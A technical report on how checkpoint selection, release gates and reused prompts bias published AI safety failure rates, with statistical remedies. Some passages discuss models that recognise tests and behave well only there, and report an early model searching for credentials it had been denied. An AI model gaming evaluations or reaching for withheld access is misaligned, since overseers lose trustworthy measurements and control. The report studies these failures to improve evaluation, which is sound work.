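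Google has also mentioned assurance evaluations without publishing their results. In April 2025, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had done both development and assurance evaluations before releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, which at that point had no model card. An unpublished held-out test can improve the company's own decision, but outsiders can't use it to correct a development score.

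### The dispute over Claude 4

In 2025, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist started a public argument about checkpoint selection and safety by criticizing Anthropic's system card for Claude 4. As nostalgebraist read the card, Anthropic ran the same evaluations on many snapshots of the model and used the results to push training towards passing them. Anthropic also seemed to be following an unstated rule of training until the model passed enough of the tests and then releasing it. Any checkpoint released under that rule will have passed, so passing is weak evidence that the model is safe.

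Nostalgebraist described two kinds of unsafe model that could pass safety tests. One detects that it is being tested and behaves well to get released. The other has learned to behave well in the tested cases but not in similar ones. A footnote added a third possibility, the closest to selection luck, that the released model might be the first "lucky roll" to pass this particular set of tests and still share the other candidates' tendency to fail similar tests.

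Two of the card's authors replied, speaking for themselves. One rejected the description of the process and said that Anthropic hadn't "iterated very hard" against its alignment assessment for this release. Much of that assessment was adaptive, with testers looking for new ways to provoke bad behavior, so there was no fixed set of prompts for the model to learn. The author conceded that this only delays the problem, because a developer that keeps training until its best testers find nothing is still training against those testers.

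The same author accepted nostalgebraist's description for some behaviors and called them mundane, giving the example of training a model to refuse harmful requests. That exception is large for the failure rates in this report, because a fixed set of unsafe prompts measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. The criticism therefore applies best to the kind of score that is easiest to publish as a percentage.

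The other author gave a different stopping rule: continue until the team is reasonably confident that no remaining problem is severe enough to delay the launch. Anthropic didn't have "a completely strict train-test separation", because it had no evaluation that it deliberately ignored until the end. But if the team had used one evaluation heavily in training, it put more weight on another. The author thought the team had done enough of this not to be concerned.

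Giving more weight to less-used evaluations is an informal way to split the data. It helps if the team remembers which results influenced which decisions, but readers of the system card can't check this or calculate how much optimistic bias remains. Claude 4 had some evaluations that had been used less than others, but no set reserved for reporting.

The second author also defended testing early snapshots, arguing that if Claude Opus 4 were hiding bad intentions, it would probably have slipped up at some point in its development, though perhaps only on the most realistic tests. This is a good reason to test many snapshots even if the final score is biased. The first author was unsure whether the audit had missed important bad behavior, and stressed that it was never meant as a proof of safety. The first author's reason for thinking that Opus 4 wasn't faking good behavior was that it lacked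 the ability.

Nostalgebraist wanted developers to get feedback from some evaluations much less often, ideally only once, after all the other work. But if the model fails that final test, the developer will presumably try to fix the problem, and the test then becomes another guide to development.

### Rejecting a model and training it to pass

Matt MacDermott argues that a developer can safely use a failed test if it discards the model instead of training it to pass. Suppose a developer has many ideas for training an aligned model, but only 10% of the resulting models are aligned. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones pass, and so do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. If the developer discards every model that fails and tries another idea at random, the first model that passes has a 90/180 = 50% chance of being aligned.

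Now suppose the developer adds to the training objective a penalty for failing the test. MacDermott assumes that a small change to a misaligned model's weights would let it pass. Training then tends to make that change and leaves the model misaligned. If every model learns to pass, the chance of alignment stays at 10%.

Choosing among saved checkpoints is more like rejecting models than training them, because the test doesn't change any weights. MacDermott's argument therefore supports using safety scores to choose a checkpoint, but not publishing those scores as a measure of safety, since every model his procedure accepts has passed the test and half of them are misaligned.

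He acknowledges that real developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next, instead of picking ideas at random, and that they aim for the highest score, not just a pass. He still thinks this is much closer to random search than to training directly against the test, and that overfitting to validation data is a far smaller problem in practice. The competition records in the previous section broadly support this view for large test sets.

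One objection is that aligned models may be rarer and tests weaker. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a pass raises the chance of alignment to 2%. MacDermott accepts this. He was arguing against the claim that a developer that detects misalignment must either stop developing AI or train against the detector. He adds that several decent, independent tests could together be as good as one excellent test. With tests that aligned models are twice as likely to pass, a model would have to pass seven to raise its chance of being aligned from 1% to above 50%. If aligned models pass each test 90% of the time and misaligned ones 45%, only about one model in 118 would pass all seven, so the developer would need a very large number of training runs.

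Another objection is that the ideas probably succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes MacDermott's test, it still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if the first fails and the second passes, the chance is only 10%, and if the first two fail and the third passes, it is 1.2%, because each failure is evidence that none of the ideas works. Developers that keep trying ideas until a model passes will always end up with a passing model, but on average only 10% of those models would be aligned, the same share as without the test.

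Checkpoints from one run share nearly all their training, so they are closer to this extreme than to MacDermott's independent ideas. A pass after many failures is therefore much weaker evidence than a pass on the first attempt, and a report that omits the failures is incomplete.

A published response to MacDermott rejects any general rule against training on a test. It uses Bayes' rule in the form

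odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × P(pass if aligned) / P(pass if misaligned).

In MacDermott's example, the odds that a model is aligned are 1 to 9 before the test, and the likelihood ratio for a pass is 9, so a model that passes has even odds of being aligned. Training on the test may reduce the ratio to 1, so that a pass carries no information. But it may also make more models aligned. If it raises their share from 10% to 60%, the developer does better than it would by rejecting failures, which yields a share of 50%.

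According to the response, a company may also be unwilling to discard several training runs that cost billions of dollars each. Only 18% of models pass in MacDermott's example, so the developer needs between five and six runs on average to get one that passes. The response recommends using good tests on disposable runs to learn which training ideas work.

Which approach is better depends on whether training for the test also teaches good behavior elsewhere. That is more plausible for refusing harmful requests than for deception. A model can learn from one harmful request how to treat similar ones, whereas training against deception might teach it to hide the signs of deception. Even when training on the test is the right decision, the developer needs other prompts to measure the result.

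### Release gates

A release gate requires a model to score well enough on a test before the developer releases it. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

The shelving shows that a failed test can stop a release, as a gate should. It also means that the public sees a selected set of models. Released models tend to have better scores than the full set developers considered releasing, partly because they are safer and partly because some of them scored well by chance.

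A release gate can bias a reported failure rate even when there is only one candidate, but the bias is serious only for models near or beyond the limit. Suppose a developer releases a model only if it fails on at most 4% of 1,000 prompts. A checkpoint with a true failure rate of 5% has about an 8% chance of passing, and when it passes, its measured rate averages 3.8%. A checkpoint with a true rate of 2% passes almost every time, so the gate hardly biases its measured rate.

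Repeated attempts weaken the gate. If the developer has twenty checkpoints with a true rate of 5% and they fail independently, the chance that at least one passes is about 81%. If the correlation between checkpoints is ρ = 0.8, the chance is a little over a quarter. A Bonferroni correction could allow for this, but the developer would have to count every attempt, including those on abandoned models.

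The history of GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2, including the news that a model was shelved, doesn't show whether OpenAI reused its test prompts. If the company trained the later model to fix the earlier one's failures and then repeated the same tests, the second result involved adaptive reuse. If it used new prompts, the second result could be unbiased.

When a model crosses some thresholds, the developer adds protections rather than delaying release. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview*, GPT-6 Astra reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity capability, and OpenAI released it with stronger protections. Other decisions don't follow a numerical limit that outsiders can check. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 didn't cross the company's second threshold for biological weapons, but wanted to know what score would have crossed it. Without a stated limit, outsiders can't calculate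 how likely the model was to pass by luck.

### What no split can repair

Splitting the evaluation set protects against choosing a checkpoint that scored well by chance on particular prompts. It doesn't help if a model behaves differently on test prompts than in real use, because both halves contain test prompts.

Suppose two checkpoints would each fail on 5% of real requests but never fail when they recognize a test. If the first recognizes 20% of the evaluation prompts and the second recognizes 60%, their measured failure rates will be about 4% and 2%. The developer will usually choose the second, which is better at recognizing tests. A separate reporting set will also give about 2%, although the checkpoint will fail on 5% of users' requests. More prompts of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 5%.

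In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this and still behave as it otherwise would, so the 96% is not an estimate of how many results are wrong.

Anthropic has tried to measure the effect of evaluation awareness by examining the model's internal activity. As cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a judge scored audit transcripts from 1 to 10 for awareness of being in a test. A score of 6 or more means the awareness appeared to be connected to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 reached that level on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema argues that Anthropic gives little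 indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Without that information, a reader can't adjust a published failure rate. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Test prompts can also differ from real use in ways unrelated to whether the model recognizes a test. Early versions of Mythos Preview took reckless actions during Anthropic's internal use, such as searching for credentials that the company had deliberately withheld. The automated audit had not shown clearly how severe these problems could be, because it did not imitate long sessions on networked computers well. A half of the audit's scenarios that had not been used to choose the checkpoint would have had the same limitation.

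A model can fail at different rates in different products, even on ordinary requests. Both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where Anthropic adds safety instructions, than through the API without them. A reporting set that contains only requests without these instructions can therefore give an unbiased failure rate for that API setting but the wrong rate for claude.ai.

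## How to divide a safety evaluation set

A developer that plans to publish a failure rate should first decide how precise it has to be. The required precision determines how many prompts the reporting set needs, and the rest can be used to select a checkpoint. Splitting the prompts in half by default can leave too few in the reporting set to support the intended claim.

### How many prompts the report needs

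When failures are rare, the claim is usually an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose a developer wants to say with 95% confidence that a checkpoint fails on less than 0.5% of prompts. If the checkpoint has no failures on n reporting prompts, the developer can make this claim once 0.995^n falls to 0.05, which takes 598 prompts. With no failures, a limit of u takes about 3/u prompts, so a limit of 1% takes about 300 and 0.1% takes about 3,000.

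That is the minimum, since a single failure raises the limit above 0.5%. The table shows how many prompts the developer needs to allow for one or two failures, and how often a checkpoint with a true failure rate of 0.1% would then pass.

| Failures allowed | Prompts needed for a limit of 0.5% | Chance of success at a true rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 598 | 55% |
| 1 | about 950 | 75% |
| 2 | about 1,260 | 87% |

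The developer has to fix the number of prompts before testing. If it keeps adding prompts after each failure until the upper confidence limit on the failure rate drops below 0.5%, it gets several chances to meet the target, and the 95% confidence no longer holds.

When failures are common, it is better to choose the number of prompts based on a target standard error. If the failure rate is q, a standard error of s requires q(1 − q)/s² prompts. At a failure rate of 5%, that is 475 prompts for a standard error of one percentage point and 1,900 for half a point.

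The number of prompts needed for selection depends on how often the checkpoints disagree. When exactly one of two checkpoints fails on a share d of the prompts, and their true failure rates differ by Δ, it takes about 0.7 × d/Δ² prompts to pick the better one 80% of the time. With a failure rate of 5% and a correlation of ρ = 0.8 between the checkpoints' failures, d is 1.9%. Selection then takes about 540 prompts if the failure rates differ by half a percentage point, and about 135 if they differ by one point.

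With 1,000 prompts and common failures, a developer that accepts a standard error of one point needs 475 prompts for reporting, leaving 525 for selection, so an even split is about right. With rare failures, reporting a limit of 0.5% requires 600 prompts. Each checkpoint then averages two failures on the remaining 400, so choosing among twenty checkpoints by these counts is mostly luck. The developer could select on harder prompts that provoke more failures, if it has reason to think the checkpoints would rank similarly on the original prompts, or it could stop choosing by score.

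### Keep related prompts together

These numbers are for independent prompts, but many safety sets contain families of prompts, such as rewordings of one request. If each family has m prompts and results within a family have a correlation of r, then n prompts give about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With families of ten and r = 0.3, 1,000 prompts are equivalent to about 270 independent ones, and it takes about 2,200 prompts to match 600 independent ones.

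If the developer assigns individual prompts at random, prompts from the same family will fall on both sides of the split, and a checkpoint's luck on one side will be correlated with its luck on the other. For families of ten split evenly, with r = 0.3, the correlation is 0.68. About two thirds of the winner's luck would therefore carry over into a score that looks independent. Assigning whole families to one side or the other prevents this.

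To do that, the developer needs to know which prompts belong together. MLCommons, a nonprofit association, collected this information from the suppliers of prompts for its safety benchmark, AILuminate. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues explain in *AILUMINATE* (2025) that suppliers could create some prompts as variants of a new seed prompt, but had to hand over the templates they used.

Each side of the split should also have the same mix of harms. Suppose a model fails on 32% of prompts of one type and 2% of prompts of each of nine other types, with 100 prompts per type. A random half of the prompts will usually contain between 40 and 60 of the first type. That variation alone typically shifts the half's failure rate by about 0.3 percentage points, and balancing the types removes this shift. AILuminate has two sets of 12,000 prompts, and both contain 1,000 prompts for each of its 12 hazard categories.

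A developer making a claim about each type of harm needs enough prompts for each. AILuminate's top grade, "Excellent", requires unsafe answers on at most 0.1% of prompts, overall and within a hazard category. On 1,000 prompts, that allows one failure, which gives an upper limit of 0.47% on the true rate. A system with a true rate of 0.3% in that category would earn the grade about one time in five. The overall grade is much more reliable because it uses 12,000 prompts. It allows twelve failures, which gives an upper limit of 0.16%.

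### More answers are not more prompts

A developer can also collect several answers to each prompt, which reduces the noise from randomness in the model's answers but not from the limited sample of prompts. Ghosh and colleagues list these two as separate sources of uncertainty, though they consider the automated judge's mistakes the largest source in AILuminate.

Let r now be the correlation between two answers by one checkpoint to the same prompt. With s answers per prompt, the squared standard error is

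q(1 − q)/n × (r + (1 − r)/s).

Larsen's repeated tests implied an r of at least 0.6 for a model sampling at a temperature of 1.0. At r = 0.6, ten answers to each of 1,000 prompts give about as much information as single answers to 1,560 prompts, and collecting more answers per prompt cannot raise that figure above 1,670.

Claims based on zero failures are even more vulnerable. Suppose a model always fails on 0.5% of prompts and never on the rest. About one time in twenty, a random set of 600 prompts will contain none that cause failures. Sampling twenty answers to each prompt would then give 12,000 safe answers. A developer that treated these answers as independent would publish an upper limit of 0.025%, a twentieth of the true rate.

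Extra answers are more useful for selection, because they reduce the luck that checkpoints don't share.

### Five ways to use a thousand prompts

The next table compares the options for twenty checkpoints and 1,000 prompts, with a failure rate of 5% and ρ = 0.8. The error columns assume that all the checkpoints are equally safe, while the last column assumes that their true failure rates vary around 5% with a standard deviation of half a percentage point.

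| Option | Optimism, in points | Random error, in points | Total error (root mean square) | Released checkpoint's true rate if checkpoints differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reuse | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 4.2% |
| Even split | 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 4.3% |
| Even pooled report | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 4.3% |
| Cross-fitting | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 4.2% |
| Final checkpoint, by a rule set in advance | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 5.0% |

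Keeping the final checkpoint gives the most accurate report because the developer can use every prompt to measure a checkpoint that wasn't chosen by its score. The 5.0% assumes that the final checkpoint is only average. Chang and colleagues found that the final checkpoint was hard to beat on accuracy, but safety can get worse during training, so a developer should check earlier runs before keeping the final checkpoint by default. If the checkpoints in those runs differed little in safety, keeping the final one loses almost nothing, but if they differed by half a point or more, choosing by score is worthwhile.

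A developer that chooses by score can use cross-fitting if a program makes the whole choice. If people also read the answers and use their judgement, a split is safer. The pooled report is still optimistic, so it makes a poor headline figure.

### Cross-fitting and nested cross-validation

For each half of the prompts, cross-fitting selects the checkpoint with the fewest failures on that half and scores it on the other half. It then averages the two failure rates. Each family of prompts should stay within one half.

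The result estimates the average true failure rate of the checkpoints that this rule picks using half of the prompts. If the developer then releases the checkpoint with the fewest failures on the full set, that checkpoint will usually be slightly safer than one picked using half. The published figure therefore tends to overstate the released checkpoint's failure rate, by about 0.1 points in the example.

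If the same checkpoint scores best on both halves, it also scores best on the full set, and the average of its two rates is its full-set rate. Cross-fitting then gives the same figure as using the full set for both selection and reporting. Cross-fitting is unbiased only on average over all possible outcomes, including those where a different checkpoint scores best on each half. A developer that publishes the cross-fitted figure when the two selections match, and uses another method when they don't, brings the bias back.

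Berman and colleagues found that intervals from cross-fitting can be too short when options are tied and samples are small. Their formula assumes that the errors on the two halves are independent, but they are positively correlated. For two tied options with independent scores, the true standard error is about 15% larger than the formula gives. For twenty checkpoints at ρ = 0.8, it is about 2% larger.

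Nested cross-validation applies the same idea to procedures that do some tuning of their own:

1. Divide the prompts into, say, five parts.
2. Set one part aside and run the complete selection procedure on the other four, including any cross-validation that the procedure uses internally.
3. Score the selected candidate on the part set aside.
4. Repeat this for each of the other parts and average the five scores.

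When the procedure only picks the saved checkpoint with the fewest failures, it has nothing to tune internally, so nested cross-validation is the same as cross-fitting with five parts. The nesting matters when the procedure also sets something by cross-validation, such as the threshold of a safety classifier. Each choice uses 80% of the prompts, so it resembles the final choice more closely than a choice based on half of them would. The estimate still describes the selection procedure and not the released model, as Sunaryono points out in *BRIDGE* (2026).

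### Harrell's case against splitting

The biostatistician Frank Harrell thinks researchers should rarely split their data. In *Split-Sample Model Validation* (2017), he calls splitting unstable with fewer than about 20,000 subjects, because a different split could give a very different result. He prefers the bootstrap, or about 100 repeats of tenfold cross-validation. Both repeat the whole modelling process many times and show how much its results vary, whereas a split tests only one of the models the process could produce.

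He also describes how researchers misuse splits. Some are disappointed by the test result, ask for another split, and don't mention the earlier attempts. Others combine the two parts after a successful test to fit a better model, which they don't test.

The objection about combining the parts matters less for checkpoints. The weights are already fixed, so the developer loses no training data by splitting the prompts and doesn't produce a new model by combining them. The objection about instability does apply. If a checkpoint fails on 50 of 1,000 prompts, different random halves of the same results give failure rates that typically vary by about 0.7 percentage points. A developer that tries several splits could easily find one with a failure rate of 4%.

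Harrell's preference for reusing all the data is reasonable when a program can repeat the choice, and cross-fitting is one way to do it. But staff might meet to read a hundred answers, decide that one checkpoint sounds evasive and drop three prompts as unfair. A program can't repeat those decisions, and neither a bootstrap nor a Bonferroni correction can fully account for them.

Harrell makes an exception when another researcher holds the test sample. Fafchamps and Labonne (2017) propose a procedure based on this idea in *Using Split Samples to Improve Inference on Causal Effects*. Researchers send their data to a third party, which divides it at random and returns one part. They explore that part freely and revise their analysis in response to colleagues and referees. Once a journal has accepted the paper, they run the final analysis unchanged on the other part and publish those results.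 Because the third party divides the data, the researchers also can't try a second split in secret.

The drawback is a smaller sample. In their simulations, the method reliably detected an effect of 0.2 standard deviations with more than 3,000 observations, but needed at least 10,000 to detect an effect of 0.1. They advise against the method when data are so expensive that the sample has to be small. A safety team with 300 expert-written prompts on biological weapons is in that position, and should probably choose its checkpoint by a rule set in advance and use every prompt for the report.

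### Correcting the winner's score without a split

A developer that has already chosen a checkpoint on the full set can still correct the checkpoint's score. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey developed a method that conditions on which checkpoint won, and Berman and colleagues describe and test it. The winner's measured failure rate must be lower than the runner-up's, so its possible values follow a normal curve cut off at the runner-up's rate. The method finds the true rate that would make the observed rate the median of this truncated curve.

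Suppose the winner has 37 failures on 1,000 prompts, the checkpoints' errors are independent, and the standard error is 6.9 failures. The correction then depends entirely on the runner-up:

| Runner-up's failures | Winner's corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 3.7% |
| 40 | 4.6% |
| 38 | 6.9% |

No correction is needed when the best checkpoint has a clear lead, and the correction is sensible when it leads by three failures. But when it leads by only one, the corrected rate is far above any rate the developer observed. This is a serious weakness because near-ties are common among similar checkpoints.

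The hybrid version uses the wider interval mentioned earlier to limit the correction. With 20 checkpoints and the error levels that Berman and colleagues use, the limit is about 3.7 standard errors from the observed rate. This lowers the corrected rate in the last row to about 6.0%, which is still implausible.

Shrinkage uses all the scores instead of only the top two. It pulls each checkpoint's rate towards the average of all the checkpoints, keeping a fraction

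α = (variance of the true rates) / (variance of the true rates + variance of the noise)

of its distance from that average. If true rates vary by half a point and the checkpoints fail independently, α is 0.34. The best of twenty checkpoints would show a failure rate of 3.4% on average. Shrinkage raises this to 4.45%, which is exactly the average true rate of the chosen checkpoint in that example.

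The usual formula corrects too much when checkpoints are tested on the same prompts. It estimates the variance of the true rates by subtracting the full squared standard error from the observed variance, but the checkpoints share part of that error, and the shared part doesn't add to the differences between them. At ρ = 0.8, the formula would typically estimate no difference between the checkpoints and give 5.0% for a checkpoint with a true rate of 4.2%. The developer should instead subtract d/(2n), where d is the share of prompts on which two checkpoints disagree. This gives an α of about 0.72 and the correct average of 4.2%.

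Berman and colleagues warn that shrinkage is unreliable with few options, because the variance of the true values is then hard to estimate. Shrinkage also attributes part of a truly exceptional option's score to luck, but in a safety evaluation this mistake at least makes the model look more dangerous than it is, not safer. If safety improves steadily during training, shrinking towards a fitted trend makes more sense than shrinking towards the average.

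### Matching the method to the aim

No method was best on every measure in the simulations by Berman and colleagues. The table shows what they recommend for describing the chosen option. They measure the gap between options in standard deviations of a single outcome.

| Aim | Tied options | Gap of 0.2 to 0.5 | Gap of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A figure that is right on average | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | No correction |
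| The smallest squared error | Shrinkage or a bootstrap correction | Shrinkage or no correction | No correction |
| An interval that contains the true value 95% of the time | Split | Hybrid method or empirical likelihood | No correction |
| Choosing the best option | Makes no difference | Choose on all the data | Choose on all the data |

A checkpoint comparison has many more observations, so these gaps need converting. With 100 observations, a gap of 0.8 is four times the noise in the measured difference. For two checkpoints with 1,000 shared prompts, a rate of 5% and ρ = 0.8, a gap four times the noise is about 1.7 percentage points. A gap of 0.2 corresponds to about 0.4 points. Most choices among neighbouring checkpoints probably fall in the left half of the table.

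Berman and colleagues also simulated experiments on a commercial website-testing platform, with 2 to 10 options, 5,700 visitors and no real effect for 82% of the options. With few options, cross-fitting had the least bias and shrinkage had the smallest squared error. As the number of options grew, bootstrap corrections came to have a smaller squared error than shrinkage. Like checkpoint choice, these experiments had yes-or-no outcomes and many near-ties, but their base rate of 63% is far from a typical failure rate.

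For yes-or-no outcomes, they recommend intervals from empirical likelihood. This method measures how much the observed results would have to be reweighted for their average to equal a proposed true failure rate, and rejects rates that need too much reweighting. It doesn't work for a checkpoint without failures, because no reweighting can then produce a rate above zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. The exact binomial limit is the right choice in that case.

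### Can a developer thin pass-or-fail results?

Data thinning divides each observation into two independent parts instead of dividing the observations into two groups. It works for a normally distributed measurement with known noise variance, but not for a single pass-or-fail result.

Suppose a program splits one result into two pieces, using any random numbers. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the changes in the probability distributions of the first and second pieces when the result switches from pass to fail. If the failure rate is q, the joint distribution of the pieces differs from that of independent pieces by q(1 − q) × Δ₁ × Δ₂. The pieces are independent only if Δ₁ or Δ₂ is zero, which means that one piece contains no information about the result.

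A developer can thin the total number of failures by assigning each prompt's result at random to one of two groups, but that is the same as an ordinary split. With dozens of failures, the developer could instead treat the failure rates as normally distributed and thin those, but it would need to know the correlations between checkpoints and would face much the same trade-off as with a split.

Splitting the answers to each prompt removes only part of the bias. A developer could sample several answers per prompt, use some to choose the checkpoint, and use the rest to report its safety. This removes the bias from chance variation in the answers. But both groups of answers come from the same prompts, so a checkpoint that happens to do well on those prompts will still look safer than it is.

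### A gate that demands a clear improvement

Sunaryono's BRIDGE uses cross-fitting to decide whether to replace a current model with the best of a set of modified versions, typically 173. It divides 1,800 labelled examples into three parts. In each round, it picks the best version on two parts and compares that version with the current model on the third. It then combines the three comparisons, resamples them 20,000 times, and accepts the update only if the gain exceeds 0.5 points in at least 95% of the resamples. If the update passes, BRIDGE picks the best version again, this time on all 1,800 examples, and deploys it.

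Sunaryono checked each accepted update on separate data and counted it as a false improvement if it was no better than the old model. On 11 new datasets, 19.1% of the updates were false improvements under a rule that accepted any apparent gain, compared with 1.1% under BRIDGE. On four other collections, BRIDGE reduced the rate from 12.5–25.6% to at most 1.7%.

Simple holdouts, which used one part of the 1,800 examples for choosing and the rest for judging, had similar error rates on the 11 datasets, at 1.3% and 3.2%. BRIDGE's advantage was that it accepted 1.1 to 1.9 times as many updates as the holdouts across the four main collections. However, it kept only 34% to 80% of the worthwhile updates that the simple rule accepted.

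When Sunaryono added the components to the simple rule one at a time, the resampling test reduced false improvements most on four of the five collections, more than separating choice from judgement did. Small apparent gains were the least reliable. Between 38% and 64% of updates with an apparent gain of half a point or less were false improvements, compared with at most 4% of those with a gain above two points.

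These were mostly small models for tabular data, not language models. The result on clinical data is also weaker than it looks, because it came from a repeat after an earlier run failed Sunaryono's own criteria, and the reduction was not statistically significant across the six data sources.

A safety team would have to change BRIDGE's standard margin. A model with a 0.5% failure rate can improve by at most 0.5 percentage points, so with the standard margin BRIDGE would reject even a perfect successor.

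### Repeated releases

A developer that releases models regularly needs a selection set that staff can use freely, a gate set for deciding whether a model is safe enough, and a reporting set to score once, after deciding to release. The gate and reporting sets need different prompts because a model that barely passes the gate has usually scored better there, by chance, than it would on new prompts.

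The effect of a failed gate on later attempts depends on what the developer learns from it. If staff learn only that the model failed, they have used one of a planned number of attempts. With five attempts, a Bonferroni correction allows each a 1% chance of error, to keep the overall chance at 5%. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.5% then takes about 920 prompts without a failure, instead of the 600 needed for a single attempt. With twenty attempts, it takes about 1,200.

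If staff read the failed answers to find out what went wrong, the whole gate set is compromised, including the prompts the model passed. Suppose a model fails on 50 of 1,000 prompts, and the developer replaces those 50 with new ones. A successor with the same true failure rate of 5%, whose failures have a correlation of 0.8 with the old model's, would fail on only about 1% of the 950 remaining prompts, because the old model passed all of them. It would also fail on two or three of the new prompts, so its measured failure rate would be about 1.2%.

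To avoid this, the developer can replace the whole set or decide before the test which prompts staff may inspect. For example, it could let staff read a random 200 of the 1,000 prompts after a failure and keep the other 800 hidden. The test still uses up one attempt on the hidden prompts, but nobody can train the next model to pass them specifically.

The developer should publish the result from the reporting set even if it is disappointing. If the developer withdraws the model instead, it has used the reporting set as another gate and needs a new reporting set for the next model.

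Prompts also need replacing once they may have leaked. A developer can test for leaks with reserve prompts from the same original pool. If a new model does much better on the old prompts than on the reserves, the old ones have probably leaked. This test needs large sets. With 1,000 prompts of each kind and a failure rate of 5%, it would reliably detect only gaps of about 2.4 percentage points or more. With 12,000 of each, it would detect gaps of 0.7 points.

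### Hidden prompts and locked machines

AILuminate does much of this. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as AILuminate needed, and MLCommons divided them into a practice test and a hidden official test. Ghosh and colleagues describe the division as a random draw from one pool. MLCommons also has reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official test to check for overfitting.

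According to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, developers can use the practice results internally but can publish only official test results under the MLCommons name. This rule separates checkpoint selection from safety reporting.

A gap between the practice and official scores may come from the automated judge rather than the developer's actions. MLCommons trained the judge on answers to practice prompts, so it may be more accurate on those than on answers to official prompts.

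Hiding the prompts also doesn't stop a developer from submitting twenty checkpoints to the official test and publishing the best result. With 12,000 prompts, a failure rate of 5% and ρ = 0.8, the optimism would be only about 0.17 percentage points overall, but 0.6 points in a hazard category with 1,000 prompts.

When an outside evaluator tests a model through the developer's service, the prompts pass through the developer's computers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot that avoids this, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2026. It hides the prompts from Google and the model's weights from the evaluator.

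The pilot used a secure enclave, a computer whose hardware encrypts its memory so that even the operator can't read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Each side checks a signed fingerprint of the software running on the machine. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the prompts, and nothing runs until both have approved the code. The enclave then releases the results to whichever side they agreed should receive them.

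The evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on AILuminate reserve prompts that no model had processed. Staff at AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, encrypted the prompts and judged the answers. A separate test with Singapore's AI Safety Institute used private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

The protection wasn't complete. AVERI accepted that some of Google's code was too difficult to rewrite in an inspectable form. Google's own services also helped verify that the machine was running the right software, so the evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent. Trask and colleagues say the main obstacle is now legal agreements and code review, not the cost of computing.

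An enclave satisfies Harrell's condition that someone else hold the test sample, but it doesn't limit how many checkpoints a developer can submit. Trask and colleagues cite the 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena as a reason to distrust benchmarks, yet a developer could test 27 variants in an enclave and publish only the best. To prevent that, the evaluator would have to receive the results first, record every submission and publish how many there were.

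### What to disclose

Current guidance on reporting mostly omits checkpoint selection. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends reporting details including the claim under test, the tasks, the exact system, the budget, and checks for problems such as contamination. It doesn't include how many checkpoints the developer compared or how it chose among them.

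A developer can supply the missing information in a few lines:

- K, the number of candidate checkpoints, including those from other seeds and abandoned runs.
- n, the number of prompts in each set, and how many families they form.
- The selection rule, and whether the developer fixed it before seeing any scores.
- Any overlap between the prompts behind the published rate and those that staff used for selection, release gates or training decisions.
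- The share of prompts on which two checkpoints typically disagree.
- The number of attempts at the release gate.

Suppose a developer discloses that it kept the best of 20 checkpoints on 1,000 prompts, that the 44 failures it published come from the same prompts, and that pairs of checkpoints disagreed on 1.9% of the prompts. A reader can calculate an optimism of 1.87 × √(0.019/2,000), or about 0.6 points, and correct the published 4.4% to about 5.0%. If some checkpoints were truly safer than others, the correction should be smaller. A reader given only the 4.4% could not tell whether it needed correcting.
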